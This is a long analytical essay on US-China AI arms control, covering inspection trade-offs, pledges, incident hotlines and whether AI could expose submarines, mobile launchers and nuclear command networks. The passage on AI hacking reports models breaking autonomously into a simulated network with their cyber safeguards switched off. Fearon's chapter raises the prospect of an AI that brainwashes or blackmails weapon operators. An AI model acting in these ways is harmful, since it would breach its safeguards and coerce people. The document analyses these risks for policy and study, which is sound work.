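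The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness. If inspections revealed only cheating, some level of inspection short of perfect would always meet this requirement, however tempting the weapons were. But inspectors usually learn other things too, and if they learn enough, the monitoring state does better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement therefore sets a maximum level of openness. No agreement is possible when the minimum exceeds the maximum, as it often does.

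The attacker hunting twelve submarines shows how this could happen. Its experts disagreed about whether its detection system worked, which left its chance of success, q, at 0.49. Inspections with a 0.80 chance of catching a breakout raised the q it needed to attack from 0.40 to 0.87, so it waited.

Suppose the inspections included re-running jobs from the rival's naval data centres, and showed that the rival had no working method of confusing the system. The pessimists would have to concede, and q would rise from 0.49 to 0.99, well above 0.87, so the attacker would strike. It would be much less afraid of its rival than before the agreement, but it would also have learned that a first strike would probably work.

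If the inspectors had instead found that the rival's decoys were excellent, q would have dropped almost to zero. But the rival knows better than the attacker how good its decoys are. If they are poor, the rival has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and the attacker may guess from the refusal that they are poor.

A less intrusive agreement might avoid the problem. The table compares three agreements, using invented figures for how much each would reveal. The fourth column shows how confident the attacker is that the experts who trust its detection system are right.

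| Inspections | Chance of catching a breakout | Strike threshold | Confidence in detection system | q | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.10 | 0.46 | 50% | 0.49 | strikes |
| Counting chips at commercial sites | 0.40 | 0.63 | 55% | 0.54 | waits |
| Re-running military jobs | 0.80 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.99 | strikes |

Of the three agreements, only the one verified by counting chips prevents an attack, because satellites reveal too little and the re-runs reveal too much. Counting chips works only because the attacker learns almost nothing about the submarines from it. If it raised the attacker's confidence to 70%, q would be 0.69, above the threshold of 0.63, and that agreement would fail too.

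Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the years between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but we can't tell from the percentage how much of the spending would have ended if inspections had been harmless.

### When civilian and military AI look alike

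The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production needs a few large, slow plants. Weapons work is small and quick, looks like ordinary explosives testing, and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases and would see whatever else was there. Similarly, very large AI training runs happen mostly in commercial data centres, but a military could adapt a finished model to sonar data on a small cluster next to its other secrets.

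*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. Vaynman and Volpe apply the idea to AI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships. Nuclear technology is harder to judge, but it sits in separate facilities, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military uses are hard to distinguish and it is widely spread through both the economy and the armed forces.

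This is why they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They argue that to check a large AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and an account of how its owner uses it. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to inspect. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship, and a warship without a crew would not need the living quarters that would help inspectors identify it.

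The conclusion that the security costs of openness inevitably outweigh the benefits is too strong for a cap on training compute, because inspectors can count chips and watch cables without seeing an algorithm. It fits much better with rules about what a model may do, because somebody would have to look at a naval model, its data or its results to find out whether it tracks submarines.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, describes the dilemma from the perspective of a government trying to avoid an attack on its AI industry. Sharing technology and developing it openly may make a rival less suspicious, but also tend to make it better able to attack. Nor can a government protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them vulnerable to show good intentions.

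### The leader and the follower

The United States and China would have different things to lose in a negotiation. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a treaty stopped American progress completely while China secretly continued at full speed, China would catch up in seven months, or in fourteen if it continued at half speed.

An American president might not be able to use all that time. Finke recommends that a country leaving the agreement give four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the United States had to wait four months after discovering the secret project, inspectors would have only three months to find it if it ran at full speed, and ten months if it ran at half speed.

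The size of the gap also affects what the leading country wants from a treaty. Finke discusses when signatories would raise the cap again. They could choose a condition that closely tracks the actual danger, such as agreement among experts that AI has become safe enough, or one that is easy to check, such as a fixed date. He argues that a larger gap lets signatories give more weight to the actual danger, provided that the leading country mainly wants to reduce it. A country with a smaller lead has more reason to insist on a condition that nobody can dispute.

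Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would want AI arms control. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. The second is that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The difference between the legal systems is real and would worry any American negotiator. But a country that is behind also has an honest reason to want limits, because it has more to fear from a rival that keeps advancing.

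China has its own reasons to avoid inspections. It has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and a small force is more vulnerable if inspections reveal where its weapons are. Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each submarine, and inspections reveal the locations of half of them, which it is then certain to destroy. Its chance of destroying the whole fleet rises from 0.54 to 0.74 against twelve submarines, and from 0.81 to 0.90 against four. If the attacker strikes only when that chance is at least 0.87, the inspections would lead it to attack the smaller fleet but not the larger one.

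Even disclosing a list of its chips could harm China. An accurate list would include chips that had arrived despite American export controls, and American officials could use it to work out how they got there. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspecting side would gain an advantage in an arms race, even if neither side attacked.

Chinese writers also describe some of these obstacles. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. He adds that verification is difficult and that the two governments lack strategic trust. On military matters, he would build on principles they already share rather than rush into substantive talks or technical cooperation. He also calls a complete ban on AI in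 nuclear command and control "unrealistic" and says both sides should consider the possible benefits of using AI there.

Sun does not sound like someone trying to draw the United States into a treaty that China plans to break. He is one scholar and does not speak for the Chinese government, but given the trade-off, we would expect such caution from the side with the smaller arsenal. The international AI rules that Dodge and Hochberg cite as evidence of China's intentions mostly concern development and governance in general. A government could favour those rules and still refuse to let anyone inspect its military data centres.

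These positions could change with domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible by making a rival's behaviour less predictable. States that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while states that expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the states that expected deception.

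### Asking narrower questions

Supporters of verified limits mainly answer the charge that inspections reveal too much by proposing checks that tell inspectors less or an agreement that covers fewer things.

The "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues proposed takes the first approach, since it would release only a pass or a fail. One precedent is the sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles from the same factory. Coe and Vaynman add that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. METR's work at Anthropic is a similar civilian example, since METR saw the confidential evidence and the public mostly got the conclusions.

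Both governments would have to trust the third party to report a violation and to keep everything else secret. In the 1990s, Iraq had reason to doubt that United Nations inspectors would keep its secrets, because American intelligence reportedly penetrated the inspection teams. METR's case was also easier, because Anthropic invited METR in and could decide what METR published. A treaty inspection would not reassure a rival if the inspected government could redact the evidence.

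A very short answer can also reveal too much if the question is wrong. Suppose the treaty banned AI that disguises submarines, and a trusted cluster checked a Chinese naval data centre for it. From a single "pass", American planners would learn that nothing at that site threatened their detection software. In the submarine example, this might move q most of the way from 0.49 to 0.99. They would learn almost nothing about submarines from a "pass" on whether a commercial data centre had stayed below a compute cap.

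So an agreement would do best to limit the few uses of AI that inspectors can check without going near nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases. Critics attacked this gap, but Iran might never have accepted a deal without it. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on very large training runs in commercial data centres.

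Vaynman and Volpe would start by making military AI easier to recognise. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, use special hardware or run on separate networks. Their precedent is rockets in the early 1960s, when nuclear missiles and space launchers had similar launch sites. Armed forces then moved missiles into hardened silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart.

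The precedent of missile silos is only partly encouraging, because armed forces built silos to protect their missiles and needed no persuading. A watermark gives a military no such protection, and a cheat could leave it off. Special hardware would be harder to fake, but it could show an attacker which data centres to hit. Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions that may not hold: any secret lead must be short, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach artificial general intelligence must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. Governments that believed these conditions held would already have much less reason to fear each other's AI.

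A limit on large training runs demands less, but it would leave both navies free to train submarine-hunting models in secret, so each government would still worry about the other's. In the table, counting chips at commercial sites lowers r from 0.60 to 0.36. That is enough to hold back an attacker with a q of 0.54, but not one whose own spying has made it 70% sure of success.

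## The case for pledges and alert channels without verification

Since 2024 the United States and China have exchanged promises and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though neither has agreed to let the other's inspectors count its AI chips. Supporters think these steps are worthwhile because a war could start by mistake. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese command network by accident, Chinese leaders might have minutes to decide whether somebody had sent it. A phone call might help them decide, unlike a count of American chips.

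Pledges and alert channels also avoid most of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in inspections. A promise or a phone call reveals almost nothing to an attacker about where the other side's submarines are, so a government with a vulnerable arsenal can accept it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to use AI in early warning, targeting or the networks that carry orders.

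The talks then stopped. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a planned second round never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025. The subject came back when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on the way home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry was more definite, announcing on 19 May that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". As the Fudan researchers noted, this shifted the subject from military competition between the two countries towards a threat they share.

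After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese list never uses the term. The difference hardly matters if SI is only a new name for AI, but it would matter if American officials later decided that an "SI incident" had to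 involve one of the most advanced models.

In the same statement, Xinhua reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and neither government has published a text.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would apply even to a single drone choosing a target, while the last would allow one officer to approve an operation at the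 start and leave the rest to machines.

Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had used similar words in September. Xinhua does not mention military decisions or indicate that Trump accepted Xi's view. The public evidence for a Shenzhen agreement on military AI therefore comes from the American side. That same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

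It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session. The governments have not explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what would happen after an alert.

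### A different standard of success

None of these commitments includes a means of verification or limits what either country's AI can do. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, accepts this about the September agreement. She writes that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. She concludes that they are not arms control and are more usefully judged as confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce misunderstanding, not to limit forces.

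By this standard, a channel succeeds if it stops one misunderstanding from turning into a war, even if both countries' AI keeps improving as fast as before. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for evidence about such measures, though she thinks today's politics and the nature of AI create new difficulties and new opportunities.

Lonergan also explains why two fierce competitors might want this. Both see AI as a source of military advantage, and both worry about how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But Lonergan notes that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Chinese officials may therefore want to use an incident channel to complain about, say, AI-written political messages, while American officials expect calls about runaway cyber agents.

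In September 2026, two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University suggested more specific commitments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans authorize an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or its strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell that this had happened.

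Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the term to justify very different amounts of automation. Bessent's descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding show the problem. An officer with ten seconds to approve 500 targets is "involved", but has no real chance to notice a mistake.

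Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, since its foreign ministry's arms control department covers AI. In Washington, several departments and the National Security Council share responsibility.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Washington think tank CNAS had made a similar case before the Beijing summit, in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wanted experts from both countries to work out what human control over nuclear use means in practice, and then to extend the talks to conventional weapons. They asked what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's unmanned ship collides with the other's. Officers who had discussed such cases beforehand would find it easier to recognise an accident.

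### What an alert can settle

Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside one of their missile-warning networks. They think there is a 30% chance that Beijing sent it as part of an attack and a 70% chance that it got there by accident. Then a Chinese officer calls to say it was an accident.

If that is all the officer says, the call gives the Americans very little information, because a government that had ordered an attack would also claim it was an accident. If Beijing would make the call in 90% of accidents and in 90% of attacks, the Americans should still think there is a 30% chance of an attack.

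A more specific call would help more. The officer could list the machines the agent had entered and explain how to shut it down. An attacker would rarely do this because it would ruin the attack. If Beijing would make such a call in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.045

The Americans can also check this information themselves, without an inspector in China, by looking at the machines and trying the shutdown method.

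Once such a channel exists, the lack of a call is also evidence. If Beijing would call in 90% of accidents and no call comes, the chance of an attack rises from 30% to 79%. A channel that one side fails to use could therefore make a crisis worse.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the usefulness of the existing US-China military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

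If American officials understand this, they should read less into silence. If a Chinese call would arrive in time in only 20% of accidents and 2% of attacks, silence should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30% to 34%. But a channel that slow would also fail to deliver a reassuring call in four out of five accidents.

One way around the problem is to make the first message easy to send. Under Jiang's proposal, a government could use the hotline to tell its rival that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is still under investigation doesn't commit the government to an explanation, so leaders might let duty officers send that message without asking for approval. The message would prove little on its own, but it would show that someone was at the other end of the line and give both sides a reason to wait for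 the next call.

The caller may not know the answer either. If the agent belongs to a private company, the government has to learn about the incident from the company before it can warn anyone. The September statements do not mention any duty for companies to report such incidents.

An alert also can't show how strong the rival is. China could report every accident promptly and honestly while secretly training a model to find American submarines. An alert can reduce the fear of an imminent strike but not the other part of r, the fear of the rival's future AI.

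The attacker with a 0.49 chance of success strikes when r is above about 0.505. Suppose r is 0.60, with 0.20 from a cyber incident that looks like the start of an attack and 0.40 from fear of the rival's future AI. A convincing call that cuts the first part to 0.03 lowers r to 0.43, and the attacker waits. If the incident accounts for only 0.05 and the long-term fear for 0.55, even a call that removes all doubt about the incident leaves r at 0.55, which is still high enough for the attacker to strike.

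An alert can reveal some information about a government's strength, which is a reason not to send one. A government that admits its agent accidentally broke into a well-defended network also reveals that the agent can get into such networks. It may prefer to stay quiet and hope nobody notices, especially if the incident exposes a method it wants to keep for a war.

### Making a promise believable

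Alerts deal with single incidents, but a government that fears what its rival will do with much stronger AI needs some reason to believe the rival's promises about the future. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could give its rivals such a reason. They imagine the United States gaining AI strong enough to overcome every other country's means of resistance, including nuclear retaliation. They doubt this is technically possible, but a rival that expected it might launch a preventive war. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even with such AI.

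Private diplomatic assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk, because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a peaceful one. A government can try to be more credible with a costly signal, which is an action that reveals its intentions or changes its incentives because it has a downside for that government. Patell and Guest describe four kinds, and some invented numbers show the problem with each.

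The first is tying hands, which means making a promise more damaging to break later. A US president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. If that damage would be 50 and the gain from attacking is 20, the promise holds. If AI then makes victory easy and raises the gain to 500, the promise fails. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The damage may also shrink, because a country that dominates all others has less need of a good reputation.

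The second kind is a sunk cost, which the government pays immediately and can't get back. Suppose a peaceful America would pay up to 100 to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive America would also want to avoid the attack, and has a prize worth 500 to protect, so it would pay up to 600. A rival that sees America pay 100 learns nothing about which kind of government it faces. The same objection applies to the third kind, instalment costs, which the government keeps paying whatever it does later.

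Patell and Guest think the fourth kind, a reducible cost, is among the more promising. The government pays first and gets the money back only if it keeps its promise. The United States might, for example, place assets worth 600 with a third party. Losing them would outweigh a gain of 500 from breaking the promise. But nobody has ever run an escrow on such a scale, and if AI made the American economy many times larger, 600 might no longer seem like much.

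All four also have what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A president may make a promise sincerely, but presidents leave office, and those who stay may change their minds once they have enormous power. If each of the next three elections had a one-in-four chance of producing a leader who would break the promise, the promise would have a 42% chance of surviving all three. The Geneva talks were a mild example of this. They lapsed when the American administration changed and took more than a year to revive. Patell and Guest see some value in constant diplomacy because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence about the people in charge.

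A government could go further and remove its option of attacking. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that can't design new superweapons, or that refuse to do so even when the government asks. If this worked, the guarantee would still hold under a new president.

They find serious difficulties with this too. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably. A model that is good at ordinary research may make discoveries that somebody else turns into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. A rival would also have to confirm that the known models had the restriction and that there were no secret models. The strongest kind of promise therefore needs much the same inspections that pledges were supposed to avoid.

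Weaker promises may still be enough, because a real rival would have doubts. It might not be sure that such powerful AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to attack. Suppose it gives each of these a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true. Then r is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and the attacker with a 0.49 chance of success strikes. If diplomacy lowers only the last probability to 0.7, r falls to 0.45 and the attacker waits. But if the rival were certain of the first two, the same diplomacy would lower r from 0.8 to 0.7, which is still far too high to prevent the strike. So a modest reassurance about intentions can be more effective when the rival is unsure about American capabilities.

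### The 2015 cyber agreement

Sceptics reply that China has made easy promises before. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement had no inspections or agreed penalties. Even Stokes and Remler, who favour talks on military AI, cite it as part of Beijing's "poor record" of compliance.

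The agreement's record is mixed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by groups it linked to China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, so the agreement can't explain the whole fall. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

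A threat of sanctions also backed Xi's promise to Obama. In the weeks before the summit, American officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies over hacking, and the pledge gave Beijing a way to avoid them. It is reasonable to think that the threat mattered more than the wording, and that the promise lost force as relations worsened.

The AI pledges compare poorly in one respect, because breaches would be harder to detect. American companies could find intruders in their own networks, and investigators could often trace them to China, so the United States had some idea of whether China was keeping its word. The United States would not notice if China removed the human step from a launch system, and China would not notice if the United States let AI run a major operation.

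The AI pledges have better prospects in another respect, because they require little sacrifice. A government that stopped stealing trade secrets gave up something valuable, but leaders generally want to keep control of their own nuclear weapons anyway, as Horowitz points out. Still, if China came to fear losing its leaders in a first strike, a pledge it could break undetected would not stop it from automating retaliation.

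An alert channel is easier to judge than either pledge, because each side can see whether the other uses it. The two governments could make routine test calls and report minor incidents before a serious one occurs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. If test calls went unanswered for days, American officials would at least know not to treat silence in a crisis as a sign of attack.

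## Could AI let one side destroy the other's means of retaliation?

An alert channel can clear up an accident, but it can't reassure a Chinese admiral who thinks American satellites will soon be able to detect his submarines. He would have much less to worry about if the chance that a disarming strike succeeds, q, would stay low however good AI became. A country that fell behind in AI could then still protect itself by threatening to retaliate.

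Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could by the mid-2030s let one side destroy the other's means of retaliation in a first strike. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also wrote the longer blog post signed pimpale. His argument is mostly about cost: a state can now defeat a missile defence by building more missiles, because a missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million. If AI did most of the engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million per missile. Satellites that search for submarines would also get cheaper. The weaker side could then no longer protect itself by building more weapons.

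Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the ability to retaliate will probably survive, because the threatened state can respond at every step, often cheaply. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a well-prepared state could keep its deterrent even against superintelligence. The only case he has no answer for is an AI that brainwashes or blackmails the people who run the weapons, and he doubts that nuclear war would be the main worry then. Fetter and Sankaran note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) that the same technologies that could expose mobile forces could also help them survive.

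### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mainly find submarines by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with the help of underwater microphones in the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. When longer-range missiles let the submarines stay near home, the Navy towed microphones closer and tapped Soviet cables. A commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted by pimpale, said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

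The Navy has probably lost that ability. A retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese submarines when a crisis began. Analysts generally consider Chinese submarines noisier, and therefore easier to find, than Russian ones.

A ship can also send out sound and listen for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. The range is only about 50 to 100 kilometres, and the sound reveals the ship's position. Even at 100 kilometres, a navy would need more than 800 ships to cover ten million square miles of ocean, and American submarines patrol an area at least that large. Chinese submarines mostly stay in protected waters near the coast. About a dozen ships could cover the Yellow Sea, though they would be within easy reach of the Chinese navy.

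Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull, but the signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect the same submarine only ten times as far away. In 2017 China developed a superconducting detector with a range of about 6 kilometres. Making it 1,000 times as sensitive would extend that range to about 60 kilometres.

Satellites are more worrying because they can search the whole ocean without first knowing roughly where a submarine is. Radar can sometimes detect the surface wake of a moving submarine, especially a shallow or fast one. Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or ice. Pimpale would use both. An attacker can wait for clear skies, which helps most against a small fleet. If the sky over each submarine is clear half the time, independently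 of the others, an attacker would wait eight days on average for a day when all of three submarines were visible, and more than 11 years for all of twelve.

To destroy a submarine, an attacker would have to strike soon after finding it or keep tracking it. According to pimpale, a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles. A submarine moving at 5 knots could leave that circle in about 23 minutes. If its last known position is two hours old, the attacker needs at least 26 charges to cover everywhere it might have gone. If the position is a day old, the attacker needs about 3,800, roughly the number of warheads in the United States' military stockpile.

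The attacker therefore has to follow the submarine, and Pimpale thinks only underwater drones could do this consistently. A submarine has trouble hearing a pursuer over its own propulsion. But drones have limited endurance, diesel engines are loud, and small drones carry their sensors close to a noisy motor. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the drone past friendly sensors or warships.

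Pimpale has some hope that submarines could be detected by the neutrinos their reactors emit, which no shielding can stop. Physicists recently detected a reactor's neutrinos using a target of only about 3 kilograms, but their detector was roughly 20 metres from the core of a large power station. At 100 kilometres, the flow of neutrinos would be 25 million times weaker. Quantum effects might make detection possible at such distances, but he treats them as speculative.

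An attacker would have the best chance by combining all these sources and using AI to pick out patterns too faint for human analysts. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It found a real but incremental improvement only from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to currently survivable submarines. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) covers Chinese, Russian and American submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

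Both forecasts would matter less if research sped up as much as it does in a scenario from Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster. They note that researchers are already using AI to separate magnetic signals from noise and to search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in those materials when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

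A tenfold speed-up is possible only if very little of the research has to happen at its old pace. If sea trials and building prototypes now take up a tenth of research time, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research goes ten times faster. If they take up half, it goes only twice as fast. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, but thinks most of the remaining work is in software, such as combining readings from different sensors and steering drones.

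He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven. That could leave a gap of one to five years in which the defender would have to rely on its existing submarines, sending them deeper, slowing them down and surrounding them with decoys. A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. In a footnote, Fearon passes on the more drastic suggestion of putting missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them.

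### Tracking mobile launchers

An American attacker would have to find China's truck-mounted nuclear missiles, but a Chinese attacker would have no such task because the United States has none. Trucks are much easier to see than submarines, and commercial radar satellites can already detect moving vehicles of that size at night and through cloud.

An attacker would have difficulty keeping mobile launchers in view. pimpale writes that radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away by the next pass. If satellites passed every minute, it could get only one kilometre away, and the area to search would be 900 times smaller. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Even with constant coverage, a launcher could escape by driving 10 kilometres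 during a missile's ten-minute flight, unless the missile can change its target in flight.

Building these satellites doesn't require a lead in AI. AI would mainly help analyze the images and combine them with intercepted signals and footage from ordinary drivers' dashboard cameras. This could shrink the area an attacker has to bombard.

The defender's countermeasures are mostly crude. It can keep launchers in deep valleys, where mountains block radar. Metal mesh over a road also blocks radar, and cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Decoys force the attacker to watch more vehicles and fire more warheads. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites, though that would be very provocative. Pimpale thinks a country could put up mesh and decoys within months, much faster than a rival could put up the satellites.

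An attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gas seeping through the mesh, and the defender would then have to seal the tunnels or electrify the trucks. But the launchers would by then be confined to a few hundred kilometres of special road, so the attacker could target the whole road. If one warhead could wreck 6 kilometres of tunnel, 80 warheads would wreck 480 kilometres, however many launchers and decoys were inside. The defender would do better to cover many short stretches of ordinary road, even though the mesh would block drivers' phone and satellite-navigation signals.

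None of this helps parked launchers. China normally keeps its mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime, and an attacker knows where the bases are. A surprise attack on the bases would not require tracking the launchers, so China's safest response to better surveillance may be to keep some of them on the road all the time. That would make them harder to destroy, but it would also raise the risk of accidents and look threatening to American analysts.

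### Disabling command networks

A government that wants to fire its missiles before they are destroyed has to detect the attack, pass the warning to its leaders, let them decide, send the order and carry it out. An attacker can gain a lot by slowing any of these steps. A missile fired from land takes about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and China. One fired on a flat path from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in about ten. If leaders need 15 minutes to understand the warning and decide, they have some time to spare against the land-based missile, but the submarine's missile would destroy their silos before they decided. Submarines give an attacker this advantage without any AI. A cyber attack that delayed the warning by 15 minutes would give land-based missiles much the same advantage.

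AI hacking has improved rapidly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the British institute's hardest simulated network, which had stronger defences than earlier ones and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

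A nuclear command network differs from this one in several ways. Much of it has no connection to the internet, so the attacker first needs a person or a piece of equipment to carry the software in. This is possible, since the Stuxnet virus reached computers at an Iranian nuclear plant that were cut off from the internet. But the software then has to stay hidden, perhaps for months, from people who are looking for it, and work at one chosen moment. A hacker who fails against a simulated company can try again, but if the defenders of a nuclear network find the software, they can fix the flaw and may also conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

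The attacker would also have to block every route an order could take. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system has more than 150 separate components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, some of them about 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests isolating the computers more strictly and using codes printed on paper that only the sender and receiver have. AI can also help defenders find flaws and repair them before an enemy exploits them.

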